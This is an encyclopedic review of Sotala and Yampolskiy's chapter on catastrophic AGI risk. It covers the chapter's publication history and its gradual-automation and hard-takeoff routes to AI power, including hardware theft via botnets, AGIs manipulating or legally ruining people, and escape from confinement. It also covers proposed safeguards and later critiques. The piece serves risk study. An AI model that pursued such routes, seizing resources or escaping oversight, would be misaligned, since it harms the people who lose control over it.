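# Sotala and Yampolskiy's "Risks of the Journey to the Singularity"

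## The chapter and the survey it came from

"Risks of the Journey to the Singularity" is a 2017 book chapter in which Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy explain why artificial general intelligence might cause a worldwide catastrophe. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can match or beat people at a wide variety of tasks, including tasks that nobody prepared it for. "Singularity" usually means a conjectured period in which machines improve their own intelligence so quickly that present models of the future fail. The chapter appears in *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*, a Springer collection that Yampolskiy edited with Victor Callaghan, James Miller and Stuart Armstrong.

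Sotala wrote most of the text while he was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, where he founded a cyber security laboratory. Their chapter is only about fourteen pages long, and little in it was new in 2017, because it is the opening part of a much longer article, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), which surveyed what others had proposed to do about the danger.

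### From draft to book

Sotala first posted the text publicly as a draft and took comments for a week, until 23 November. That version, *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, had a third author, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (SI), later renamed MIRI. The three hoped to publish it in the sequel to *Singularity Hypotheses*, an academic collection on the same theme. Sotala told readers that the paper did not aim to argue strongly for a position, though it commented on other people's proposals from "an SI-ish point of view".

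MIRI published the work in July 2013 as a technical report, now with two authors. In his announcement, also titled *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, Sotala wrote that the report had 82 pages and more than 250 references. He called it the first comprehensive survey of the field and said he had done the vast majority of the writing.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* reached a journal through an event that the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström organised. *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, received the manuscript in April 2014 and published it online on 19 December, in its January 2015 issue. Citations therefore differ on the year. The article's catalogue entry gives January 2015, while the University of Louisville lists it under 2014.

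Sotala and Yampolskiy published a *Corrigendum* on 21 May 2015 that corrected the article's reference list but left its argument unchanged. It reprinted 33 entries, all for works by Ben Goertzel, Robin Hanson, Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky, sometimes with co-authors. The article cites by number, and some numbers had led to the wrong works. For example, 109 pointed to Goertzel's "Thoughts on AI morality" instead of his "Coherent aggregated volition".

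Sotala and Yampolskiy split the article into two chapters for the 2017 book. The case for worrying about AGI became the Risks chapter, and the rest became the next chapter, "Responses to the Journey to the Singularity", which is about sixty pages long. In *Academic Papers*, the publication list on his website, Sotala describes both chapters as reprints "with some minor edits".

### Definitions, argument and scope

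Throughout the chapter, Sotala and Yampolskiy call a risk catastrophic if it might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and kill ten million people or more, and existential if it threatens human extinction. Other writers also use "existential risk" for lasting damage to humanity's prospects. Sotala and Yampolskiy also distinguish sharply between AGI and "narrow" AI, which handles only particular domains such as chess. They say they do this for simplicity and don't assume that the real boundary is so sharp.

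Sotala and Yampolskiy borrow three scenarios for the speed of events from Bugaj and Goertzel's *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, a 2007 essay on how people and early AGIs should treat each other. Under capped intelligence, something prevents every AGI from passing a set level of intelligence, roughly that of humans. In a soft takeoff, AGIs become far more powerful than people, but slowly enough for people to keep dealing with them. In a hard takeoff, an AGI gains power extraordinarily fast and takes effective control of the world.

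Bugaj and Goertzel used "hard takeoff" to mean one that takes months or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy extend the limit to a few years, because even that might be too little time for society to react. A two-year takeoff therefore counts as hard under their definition but not under the earlier one, so anyone comparing their view of hard takeoff with someone else's should first check what time limit each uses.

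"Risks of the Journey to the Singularity" argues that AGIs could gain power gradually or suddenly. Machines already do many human jobs, and AGIs could do most of the others better, so people would hand over more and more decisions until they could no longer easily take them back. Or AGIs might gain power suddenly, because cheap hardware lets someone run a great many copies at once, or because AGIs design faster hardware for themselves or ever more intelligent successors. In either case, an AGI that was merely indifferent to people could still be deadly, because resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal, and nobody knows how to write human values down completely enough for a machine to follow them. Since the two routes to power are alternatives, refuting one does not refute the other.

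Sotala and Yampolskiy consider only harm that an AGI's owners did not intend. They accept that AGIs could give overwhelming military, economic or political power to whoever controls them, and that this could be catastrophic in some cases, but they do not cover deliberate misuse.

That is a large exclusion, as Turchin and Denkenberger's later *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* shows. It sorts dangers by how capable the AI is and by who or what causes the disaster, which could be a careless operator, a terrorist, a company that gambles on profit, the AI itself, or several parties locked in a race. Turchin and Denkenberger describe several dozen scenarios and find the risks "much more diverse" than public debate suggests, even though they count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe, a far higher bar than ten million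 deaths. Many of the scenarios need no AGI. A computer virus with some narrow AI in it might spread across many kinds of hardware, or a military command error might turn a robot army on people. In another scenario, two advanced AIs might go to war. The Risks chapter can still be right, but a complete answer to the problem it describes would leave many other ways for AI to cause a disaster.

### What the split changed

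Sotala's list describes the edits as minor, but a few affect the argument. The most important concerns Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that became a standard work on AGI risk. In a footnote to the article, Sotala and Yampolskiy explain that the book appeared after they had written the paper and that the publication schedule left no time to take proper account of it. In the Risks chapter, they partly make up for this by matching Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence to their own hard takeoff scenarios. A speed superintelligence does whatever a human intellect can do, only much faster, and would result from a speed explosion, in which AGIs keep designing faster hardware to run on. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, and would result from an intelligence explosion, in which AGIs keep designing cleverer AGIs. A collective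 superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system. Sotala and Yampolskiy give it no scenario of its own, and say only that a hardware overhang, a surplus of cheap computing power when AGI software arrives, could lead to any mixture of the three.

They also updated the article's supercomputer figures from November 2012 to June 2016. The fastest machine stays at 10¹⁶ floating-point operations per second, while the five-hundredth fastest rises from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. A smaller edit seems to reflect a change in the field, as the people who worked on the morals of advanced AGI are called the "AGI ethics" community in the article and the "AI risk" community in the 2017 chapter.

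Splitting the survey into two chapters had a side effect more serious than any edit. In the article, the views of people who reject the case for risk came directly after it, because the first response in the survey is to do nothing. That material went into the Responses chapter, so the Risks chapter lacks it.

The sceptics have different objections. The computer scientists Gordon Bell and Gordon Moore and the cognitive scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Steven Pinker think AGI is far off. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann considers ethical concern a scarce resource that nobody should waste on unlikely futures. Blay Whitby, who writes on the ethics of AI, sees no particular reason why AGIs would act against people. Others doubt that superintelligence is possible. Drew McDermott points out that there are no good examples of algorithms that allow endless improvement, and David Deutsch holds that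 human minds are already universal reasoners, so a computer could at best speed up the testing of theories.

Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that doing nothing makes sense only for someone who is confident of at least one of four things: that AGI is very remote, that it carries no major risk, that no useful work is possible yet, or that human extinction would not matter. They compare the chance of AGI with that of an asteroid impact. Even a high estimate of one civilisation-threatening impact in a hundred thousand years gives a chance of about 0.1 per cent per century, yet people think the problem worth studying, and AGI within a century seems more likely than that. The comparison supports only studying the question, which is all they use it for. They answer those who doubt superintelligence by arguing that AGI could be dangerous without it. An AGI that could copy itself at will, or that merely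 thought twice as fast as a person, would have a great advantage even if it were no more intelligent. This is a good reply to Deutsch, though it makes the argument depend on numbers and speed rather than intelligence, and therefore on assumptions about hardware.

### The other half of the survey

Most of the article reviews proposed responses. Sotala and Yampolskiy sort them into action by society, external constraints (limits people impose on an AGI from outside) and internal constraints (features of the AGI's own design), and evaluate each class. Most measures that leave the AGI's goals alone turn out either to provide more time or to need a trustworthy AGI before they can work.

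One proposal is to absorb AGIs into society through law and trade. Hanson, an economist, suggests that people need not care much what AGIs want as long as the AGIs respect property rights. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that somebody must enforce the law against AGIs that never adopt cooperative values. Humans could not do this once AGIs became powerful enough, so the enforcers would have to be AGIs with the right values, and building those was the original problem. The plan would also fail in a hard takeoff. Proposals for AGIs to police one another have the same problem, and the policing AGIs might also unite against humans.

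The chapter gives regulation qualified support. Regulation would have to be worldwide, since one uncooperative country might be enough for a catastrophe, and AGI research is harder to detect than a nuclear weapons programme. But countries have brought many technologies under international rules, and Sotala and Yampolskiy rank an AGI arms race among the worst possible scenarios. They do not consider abandoning AGI viable, because they know of no case in which people permanently gave up a technology with so many uses. They are more favourable to merging with machines, above all by "uploading", which means running a human mind on a computer. Uploads might reduce the AGIs' initial lead, although AGIs would probably overtake them in the end.

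Confinement means keeping an AGI in a closed environment and restricting its contact with the outside world. Sotala and Yampolskiy like it as a first line of defence because even a project that had not planned for safety could easily adopt it, but they worry that such a project might then think it had done enough. They expect confinement to be useless against an AGI far more intelligent than its keepers.

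Sotala and Yampolskiy consider an "oracle", an AGI that only answers questions, a promising but risky stepping stone. Its owners could easily turn it into a freely acting agent, and they would have a strong incentive to do so in fields such as high-frequency trading, where decisions take fractions of a second. People also stop checking advice that they have come to trust. Sotala and Yampolskiy see equal promise and risk in motivational weaknesses, which are dispositions that make an AGI easier to control, such as caring little about the distant future or having goals that a small reward fully satisfies. An arms race would encourage developers to remove these weaknesses.

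The remaining proposals concern the AGI's own values, and Sotala and Yampolskiy find problems with several of them. Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics are too ambiguous to program, and when made precise they contradict each other in many situations. A purely utilitarian AGI might rewire human brains for constant pleasure. An AGI that learns from rewards, or that comes out of artificial evolution, may behave well only in its tests.

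Value learning fares best. The AGI would infer what people value by studying them and, in the more ambitious versions, work out what they would want if they knew more and thought longer. Of the approaches that start from an explicit ethical theory, Sotala and Yampolskiy find that only this one accounts for how complicated human values are. But it may be impossible to formalise or take too much computation. The best-known version, "coherent extrapolated volition", comes from Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, and the leaning that Sotala admitted in the draft probably shows here, though the survey notes that the scheme is vague and has several critics. The fallback is an AGI with a human-like mind. It might be easier to build but less reliable, since a small departure from the human pattern could produce values most people would reject, and humans themselves have often abused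 power.

Sotala and Yampolskiy support two ideas more tentatively. An "AGI Nanny" would be a somewhat superhuman system that guards the Earth and holds back more advanced AGIs for a set period. Its makers would have to specify its goals precisely, and it is unclear whether this would be any easier than for a free agent. Formal verification would require a mathematical proof that a change to an AGI's program leaves its goals intact. The authors suspect that such proofs may be impossible, but they want people to try because they see no other way to gain high confidence.

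In their conclusion, Sotala and Yampolskiy side with those who see more funding for research into safe AGI as the main remedy. For the nearer term, they favour regulation, merging with machines, confinement, oracles and motivational weaknesses. For the long term, they favour value learning, followed by human-like designs. The nearer term was "the medium term" in the article but is "the short term" in the summary of the Responses chapter.

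### Two expectations and how they stand in 2026

All versions open with the same forecast from other researchers, that AGI will arrive within twenty to one hundred years. Because the wording did not change, the window opens in 2033 when counted from the technical report and in 2037 when counted from the book. The surveys of AI researchers collected in Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gave median dates between 2040 and 2061, which fall inside both windows.

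Prominent forecasts now fall before the survey's range. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal, in "'It's Soon'", reported that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years and keeps moving his estimate nearer. His co-founder Shane Legg, whose plan for a venture-capital approach to funding safe AGI appears in the survey, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with 65 per cent as a provisional estimate, according to Digg's November 2026 item "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot". Both men are forecasting the success of their own company, and "minimal" may be a lower bar than the survey's. Still, the early end of the range no longer looks early. Sotala and Yampolskiy had warned against trusting the range, because experts had a terrible record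 at predicting AGI, and advised responding to ignorance by widening the error bars in both directions.

On regulation they were less cautious. They wrote that mainstream academics did not see AGI as a serious threat, so rules for AGI seemed "unlikely in the near future". Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...". These powers came more than eleven years after the prediction, so whether it was right depends on what counts as the near future. Sotala and Yampolskiy's expectation that rules for AI applications would probably not reach basic research has held up better. The EU's AI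 Act, which gives the Commission its new powers, exempts AI that developers build solely for scientific research and development.

### Reception

Within a few years, researchers were treating the survey as the standard earlier overview of the field, but one that needed updating. Everitt and colleagues call it extensive, say that the field has grown significantly since, and offer newer references. Much of the growth came from research agendas that groups at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and Berkeley produced in 2016 and 2017. Several of these agendas tried to turn abstract questions about AGI into concrete machine learning problems. Everitt and colleagues therefore list problems first, such as how to specify an AGI's goals or whether it will let people correct its mistakes, and then discuss proposed solutions.

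Turchin and Denkenberger cite the survey as a full taxonomy of the ways to align AI with human values, and then build a taxonomy of the risks. In both cases the survey is cited for its catalogue of literature and proposals, most of which ended up in the Responses chapter. Sotala developed the opening argument further in a second *Physica Scripta* article, "How Feasible is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?" (2017), on the speed of a takeoff, and in a book chapter, "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk" (2018), on the variety of routes to disaster.

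## The first route to power: gradual automation

The gradual route starts with the ordinary business decision to replace a worker with a machine that does the job about as well and costs less than a salary. The machine is often also faster, works longer hours and makes fewer mistakes. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that a machine can take over just the hard part of a skilled job, so the employer can give the rest to someone with less training.

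Engineers often have to heavily modify or redesign narrow AI for each new task, which slows automation. People are left with the work that needs adaptability, and this work makes up a growing share of the economy as machines do everything else more cheaply. Each round of automation therefore raises the reward for building a machine that can learn any job. Once AGI exists, employers can automate nearly all the remaining jobs at little extra cost.

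People use the first AGIs as tools, but the AGIs make more and more decisions on their own. A company that replaced its accountants with machines ten years ago can't easily get rid of the machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that AGIs would become ever harder to replace, even if they stopped being subservient. Control can pass to AGIs without anyone deciding to hand it over, because many people each make a sensible decision to automate one job. A soft takeoff gives people time to correct AGIs as they grow more powerful, but it doesn't remove the problem. It would allow many AGIs to compete, and those least constrained by goals such as respecting human values might win.

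Sotala and Yampolskiy use "wielding power" in a broad sense. An AGI wields power if it runs a company as chief executive, but also if it does the many small tasks that the company's human managers rely on. This broad sense may make it too easy to accept that AGIs will gain power, since a city relies on its electricity grid without being ruled by it. Reliance becomes dangerous only if the system might do something other than what people want, so the gradual route needs the separate argument that AGIs might not share human values.

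### Jobs and military targets

Some of Sotala and Yampolskiy's evidence for automation now looks weak. They cite Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who argued in *Race Against the Machine* (2011) that computers had partly caused high unemployment in the United States by replacing workers faster than they could retrain. Unemployment was then about 9 per cent. By 2016 it had fallen to about 5 per cent while computers kept improving, so the recession that began in 2007 better explains most of the earlier unemployment. This weakens the example more than the argument, since Sotala and Yampolskiy expect people to run out of other jobs only when machines become generally intelligent. But that also means employment figures from before AGI can provide little support for the argument.

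Sotala and Yampolskiy's military example needs a similar correction. In 2000, the US Congress told the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. They cite these targets as a sign of the demand for automation but do not say whether the military met them.

The Army missed the ground target by a wide margin. The *UGS Roadmap Addendum* (2012) by RS JPO, the Pentagon's joint robotics office, still presented the office as ready to lead the effort. But the Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, said the goal had proved too expensive and technically too difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*. Ten years after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) described the Army's main robotic fighting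 vehicle as still in development and controlled by human operators in other vehicles.

The aircraft programme did little better. Armed drones were in regular use by 2010, but the Predator and the Reaper were slow and unsuited to attacks deep inside defended territory. The Navy's X-47B, an experimental jet for testing unmanned strikes from aircraft carriers, did not fly until February 2011.

Congress wanted military automation and funded it, but did not get it on time. This fits the claim that narrow systems struggle where conditions vary, as they do on a battlefield. The delay also suggests that the strength of an incentive is a poor guide to how quickly automation will happen.

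### Too fast to check, too trusted to question

Sotala and Yampolskiy give better evidence later in the 2015 survey, when they discuss oracles. High-frequency trading is too fast for a person to approve each trade. Military planners want to move operators from "in the loop", where a person must order each attack, to "on the loop", where a person watches and can intervene. Some missile defence systems already give the operator only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledge that these systems are automatic rather than autonomous, since they carry out a fixed sequence of actions in a predictable setting. But they expect the same pressure to automate wherever the stakes are high, opponents are active and speed matters. Anyone whose rivals have given control to machines may have little choice but to do the same.

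People may also give up control when they have plenty of time. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn's discussion of APACHE, an expert system that advises doctors. As doctors come to trust APACHE, they may start to act on its recommendations automatically, and a colleague who disagrees may find it harder to object. Eventually the program could in effect be making clinical decisions, though formally it would still only advise. Officials also have a motive to defer to an AGI, because following it would protect them from blame even better than following a procedure to the letter does. Some military robots locate snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers always fire where the robot points, giving the robot its own gun would change little.

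The APACHE case is only a forecast of how doctors might behave. The trading and weapons cases are real, but in them people have given up control over individual decisions while keeping control over the system. A bank can switch off its trading program, and a commander can choose not to deploy a missile defence battery. The gradual route ends in catastrophe only if people lose control over the systems too, and they would have to depend on machines in so many places that switching them off would itself be a disaster.

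### Could people simply retire?

Hanson accepts that machines will probably outgrow people but denies that this must end badly. *Prefer Law To Values* (Hanson 2009) compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to live in. A sensible emigrant looks for peaceful neighbours and good terms of trade, and cares much less about the neighbours' values. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, the choice is more like choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson expects the robots' world to be so rich that human savings would buy a comfortable life at its margins. *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that modest savings could be enough, because interest rates have long been high and wages are now far above subsistence.

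Hanson argues that AGIs might honour the property of people they no longer needed in *Meet the New Conflict, Same as the Old Conflict* (2012), a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. He treats the conflict between humans and AIs as one more conflict between generations. Rich societies mostly keep their promises to the retired, although crime, taxes and inflation reduce what they receive. If courts strictly enforced retirement and inheritance contracts, later generations would hesitate to break them for fear of undermining the contracts their own economy depended on. Hanson concedes that this might not work in every scenario, but considers it far more workable than trying to prove that an AI and all its successors will always have benign values.

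The LessWrong post *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, whose author initially doubted Hanson but was later partly persuaded, presents the problem as a calculation. At first glance, the powerful would seize people's property whenever its value, minus the cost of taking it, exceeded the value of anything its owners would produce with it. Hanson argues that this cost would be higher than it first appears. His argument depends on AGIs using the same law among themselves as with humans, and on their being unable to make exceptions safely. Human societies have often made such exceptions, seizing a minority's property while still enforcing contracts among everyone else.

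Sotala and Yampolskiy object that only trustworthy AGIs could enforce such laws. A related argument is that AGIs might find it more profitable to trade with people than to harm them, since under the principle of comparative advantage even someone who is worse at every task can gain by specialising and trading. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that the principle doesn't guarantee anyone a living wage, and that AGIs strong enough to remove people could replace them with better trading partners.

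The economic historian Gregory Clark gives the example of Britain's working horses. In 1901, 3.25 million of them were ploughing fields, pulling carriages and carrying soldiers. By 1924 the combustion engine had reduced their number to under two million. Clark points out that every horse could have kept its job at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed.

The comparison with horses is a good answer to the argument from trade, but it works poorly against Hanson because his retired humans would live on savings. Horses owned nothing, so when their labour lost its value they had no other income and no legal claims. The comparison does fit the many people who have no savings, and Hanson's plan would need some form of redistribution to cover them.

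Sotala and Yampolskiy's better reply to Hanson is that AGIs could ruin people legally. A much cleverer trader could talk people into one bad bargain after another, or sell them addictive products, until they had almost nothing left. AGIs that understood human psychology could also spread values that shifted more power to themselves. The fear of breaking contracts that Hanson relies on would not protect people, because AGIs could do all this without breaking any.

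Even if Hanson is right, people still lose control, because in his good outcome machines run the economy while people watch. He therefore hardly disputes that machines could gain power through gradual automation, but he does dispute that this power would lead to harm.

### Later versions of the argument

Sotala returned to the gradual route in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016). He counts it as one of four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage and notes that it can combine with the sudden ones. An AI that had slowly acquired a great deal of power might then find a way to increase it quickly.

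Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) explains which companies might give up control first. Established companies may hold back because they have a lot to lose if an AI malfunctions. A start-up has less to lose, and could give several AIs a company and a little money each, risking only that money. American law may already allow this, since a person can register a limited liability company, sign an agreement that it will act as an AI determines, and then withdraw. If such companies did well, their older rivals would have to copy them. Sotala says this could lead to a "race to the bottom of human control", and expects some firms to take part despite the danger. Financial firms still trust algorithms with enormous sums, even though faulty trading software cost Knight Capital 440 million dollars in 2012.

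Sotala also lowered the amount of power that an AI would need. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), he defines a "major strategic advantage" as enough technological and other advantages to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI could have this without being able to take over the world. This lower threshold matters for the gradual route because automating a few vital industries might be enough to reach it.

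Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) discuss this route most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without human work and thought. A government funded by taxes on wages needs productive citizens, and a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. If AI supplied both the revenue and the soldiers, the government could ignore its people, as an oil state can. Competition would push firms and countries to rely on AI in this way, since those that insisted on human oversight would fall behind.

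In this version, people as a whole could lose their influence even if every AI did what its owner asked, so making individual AIs obedient would not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food or land because AI systems can pay more for scarce resources. Hanson's retirement is a pleasant form of relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in the obvious remedy, which is for the state to tax AI profits and support everyone from the proceeds. People would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

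Sotala and Yampolskiy cite labour's share of American GDP, which has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, to show how much the economy still relies on people. The figure is also evidence against their argument, because workers evidently did not become dispensable even with tractors, assembly lines and computers. Their argument depends on AI being different. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI could do those too.

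Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as the force driving history and people as onlookers. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the resistance that might slow it. He cites the Luddites, who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike and demanded rules on AI. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled and may organise better than weavers could. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

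Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say too little about conflict in their scenario, though they do ask why people would not notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that states with AI police could put down unrest. Jedlička's precedents are not very encouraging, since he grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. His point about different countries is stronger, because one large economy that kept people in charge and still prospered would refute the prediction of global disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect any such economy to lose out to its rivals, and there is no evidence yet to settle the matter.

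### Measuring automation and measuring control

Researchers can now directly measure how much varied paid work machines can do. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. When the index launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, which is little guide to how later agents perform. Sotala and Yampolskiy could only assume that general systems would one day take over jobs without being redesigned for each one, and a high score would support that assumption. Even a perfect score would not be evidence that people had lost control, because people set each project on the index, judge the result and can reject it.

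Loss of control would be easier to look for inside a company. Suppose a company orders its software developers to double their output with AI. They succeed, and the share of their changes that the company later reverses does not rise.

This would give the employer a reason to continue. But if the AI wrote code faster than people could review it, a company that wanted the full benefit would have to let its reviewers read less carefully or have machines do the reviewing too. A steady rate of reversals would make either choice look safe, even though that rate reflects only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Sotala and Yampolskiy claim that such a company would eventually be unable to go back. To test that, someone would have to take the AI away for a while and see whether the developers could still maintain their software.

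## The second route to power: a sudden jump in numbers, speed or intelligence

In a hard takeoff, people would have little time to notice what was happening, whereas a company that relies too heavily on AI may have years to notice its mistake. Sotala and Yampolskiy think a hard takeoff could come from a hardware overhang, a speed explosion or an intelligence explosion. These processes could also reinforce one another. For example, a million copies of an AGI could share the work of designing a better chip.

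### More copies

If computers improve faster than AGI software does, the surplus hardware, or overhang, could be enough to run thousands or millions of AGIs, possibly thinking much faster than people. To show that hardware might already be sufficient, Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Bostrom's estimate of the human brain's computing power, 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the roboticist Hans Moravec's, 10¹⁴. They put the fastest supercomputer of June 2016 between the two, at 10¹⁶ floating-point operations per second, but warn that the comparison is rough because there is no reliable way to convert between the units.

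Their supercomputer figure is too low. China's Sunway TaihuLight, which led the June 2016 ranking, ran at 9.3 × 10¹⁶ floating-point operations per second, almost equal to Bostrom's estimate. The American machine El Capitan, which led the November 2025 ranking, ran at about 1.8 × 10¹⁸. If the units were comparable, it could run 18 human-level minds on Bostrom's estimate or 18,000 on Moravec's. Faster computers would raise both numbers without changing the ratio between them.

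The number of copies depends on how much computing the AGI's program needs, and the brain may be a poor guide to that. Current AI development gives a better reason to expect many copies. Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so whoever trained the first AGI this way would already have the hardware to run a great many. This differs from the original scenario, in which surplus hardware exists before the software does, but the result would be similar.

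How suddenly the copies took over people's work would depend on the size of each improvement. Sotala and Yampolskiy contrast a long series of upgrades, each making the software 1 per cent better, with a single upgrade that takes it from chimpanzee level to roughly human level. The small upgrades would give employers and governments time to adapt. An AGI could also get a temporary boost by spending all its money on renting computing power from a company such as Amazon or Google.

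An AI might even steal the hardware. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that criminals already run networks of up to 350,000 hijacked computers, and that the Slammer worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A large AI model would be much harder to spread than a small program like Slammer, because it needs a lot of memory and very fast connections between chips, which hijacked home computers lack. Stolen space in a data centre would suit it better, but there are far fewer data centres to break into.

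Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report by a team under Legg and Marcus Hutter, treats increasing the number of AGIs as a route to superintelligence in itself. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news article on the report, a thousand AGIs that multiplied tenfold every year would number a hundred million after five years. If they shared what they knew and thought a hundred times as fast as people, they would together count as a superintelligence, even if none was individually more intelligent than a human. The calculation assumes that the computing power for them grows just as fast, and the report discusses six obstacles to progress beyond AGI.

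### Faster thinking

In a speed explosion, an AGI that thinks at human speed designs hardware that lets it think faster. It then needs less time to design the next generation. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made an argument of this kind in 1985.

If the first generation takes two years and each generation doubles the designers' speed, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. Ten generations take just under four years, and the tenth takes about a day and a half. By the end, the AGIs think about a thousand times as fast as they did at the start.

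Now suppose that every generation also needs six months of work that nobody can speed up, such as fitting out a factory. The AGIs end up just as fast, but new generations arrive at least six months apart, so ten generations take about nine years. That is too long for a hard takeoff even by Sotala and Yampolskiy's generous definition, so a modest fixed delay turns this hard takeoff into a soft one.

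Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that a rapid speed explosion would require machines to do most of the work of making hardware, but they think this may already be possible when AGI arrives. They also cite Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who suggest that a shortage of capable researchers holds companies back more than the difficulty of physical experiments does. This is doubtful for computer chips, though it may be true of research in general, because a modern chip spends around three months in the factory and a new factory takes years to build. Cleverer engineers could shorten these times, but thinking faster would not make the materials react faster. Software improvements could also make an AGI think faster, and they would not need a factory.

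### Cleverer successors

The intelligence explosion, in which AGIs design increasingly intelligent AGIs, is the best known of the three scenarios. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965.

Yudkowsky argues that such an explosion is likely because a mind that could edit itself directly could improve the processes it uses to improve itself, which no mind has been able to do before. Natural selection made humans more intelligent, but selection itself worked in much the same way throughout. People have since invented writing and science, but they cannot rewrite the brain processes that produce their intelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that there must be powerful improvements for a self-editing mind to find, and that these must make it considerably better at finding more.

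John Storrs Hall, who writes on AI and nanotechnology, doubts that a lone AGI would take off in this way. A company that makes its own electricity, computers and office chairs will usually fall behind one that buys them, and Hall thinks an AGI that worked only on itself would fall behind for the same reason. It would do better to concentrate on what it was good at and trade for the rest. But a community of AGIs that traded with one another could improve very rapidly and surpass humans.

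This would change who ended up in control more than how fast it happened. People who fear a lone AGI might hope to stop it by watching one laboratory, but that would not help against an economy of AGIs. Hanson also expects very fast growth, with the economy doubling in months instead of years, but he sees this mainly as an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution.

### Would each improvement make the next one easier?

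Whether self-improvement explodes depends on how much each gain in intelligence helps with the next. Suppose a system's intelligence, I, grows at a rate of Iᵏ, where k measures how well intelligence turns into further progress. If k is 1, growth is exponential. If k is more than 1, the formula reaches infinity in a finite time, so some physical limit would have to stop the growth before then. If k is between 0 and 1, intelligence keeps growing without exploding. A system that starts at 1 reaches 100 after 0.99 units of time if k is 2, after 4.6 units if k is 1, and after 18 units if k is one half.

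Yudkowsky has argued that self-improvement should either fizzle out or explode, because a soft takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. But in the formula, every value of k between 0 and 1 gives steady growth that neither fizzles out nor explodes. Yudkowsky could reply that a self-editing mind would also discover better ways to improve itself, which would raise k. That assumes such discoveries don't become harder too.

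A sceptical post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes an even slower case. In chess, large increases in computing power bring ever smaller improvements in play. If designing machines is similar, the growth rate of intelligence might depend only on the logarithm of intelligence, so intelligence would rise barely faster than linearly. The author finds such diminishing returns very plausible but admits that nobody knows whether machine design resembles chess.

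The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. For example, keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took about eighteen times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He also points to bottlenecks, physical limits, and tasks such as weather forecasting, in which exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady improvement. Thorstad thinks that anyone who predicts an explosion needs strong evidence that AI research will avoid these problems.

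Yampolskiy has raised similar doubts himself. "Diminishing Returns and Recursive Self Improving Artificial Intelligence", which he wrote with Andrew Majot for the same 2017 book, argues that diminishing returns might make self-improving AI less of a problem than some researchers fear. Elsewhere Yampolskiy has written that a system would probably find the easy improvements quickly and then make rarer and smaller ones. The Risks chapter does not depend on endless improvement, however, because an AGI could become powerful enough to be dangerous well before it ran into diminishing returns.

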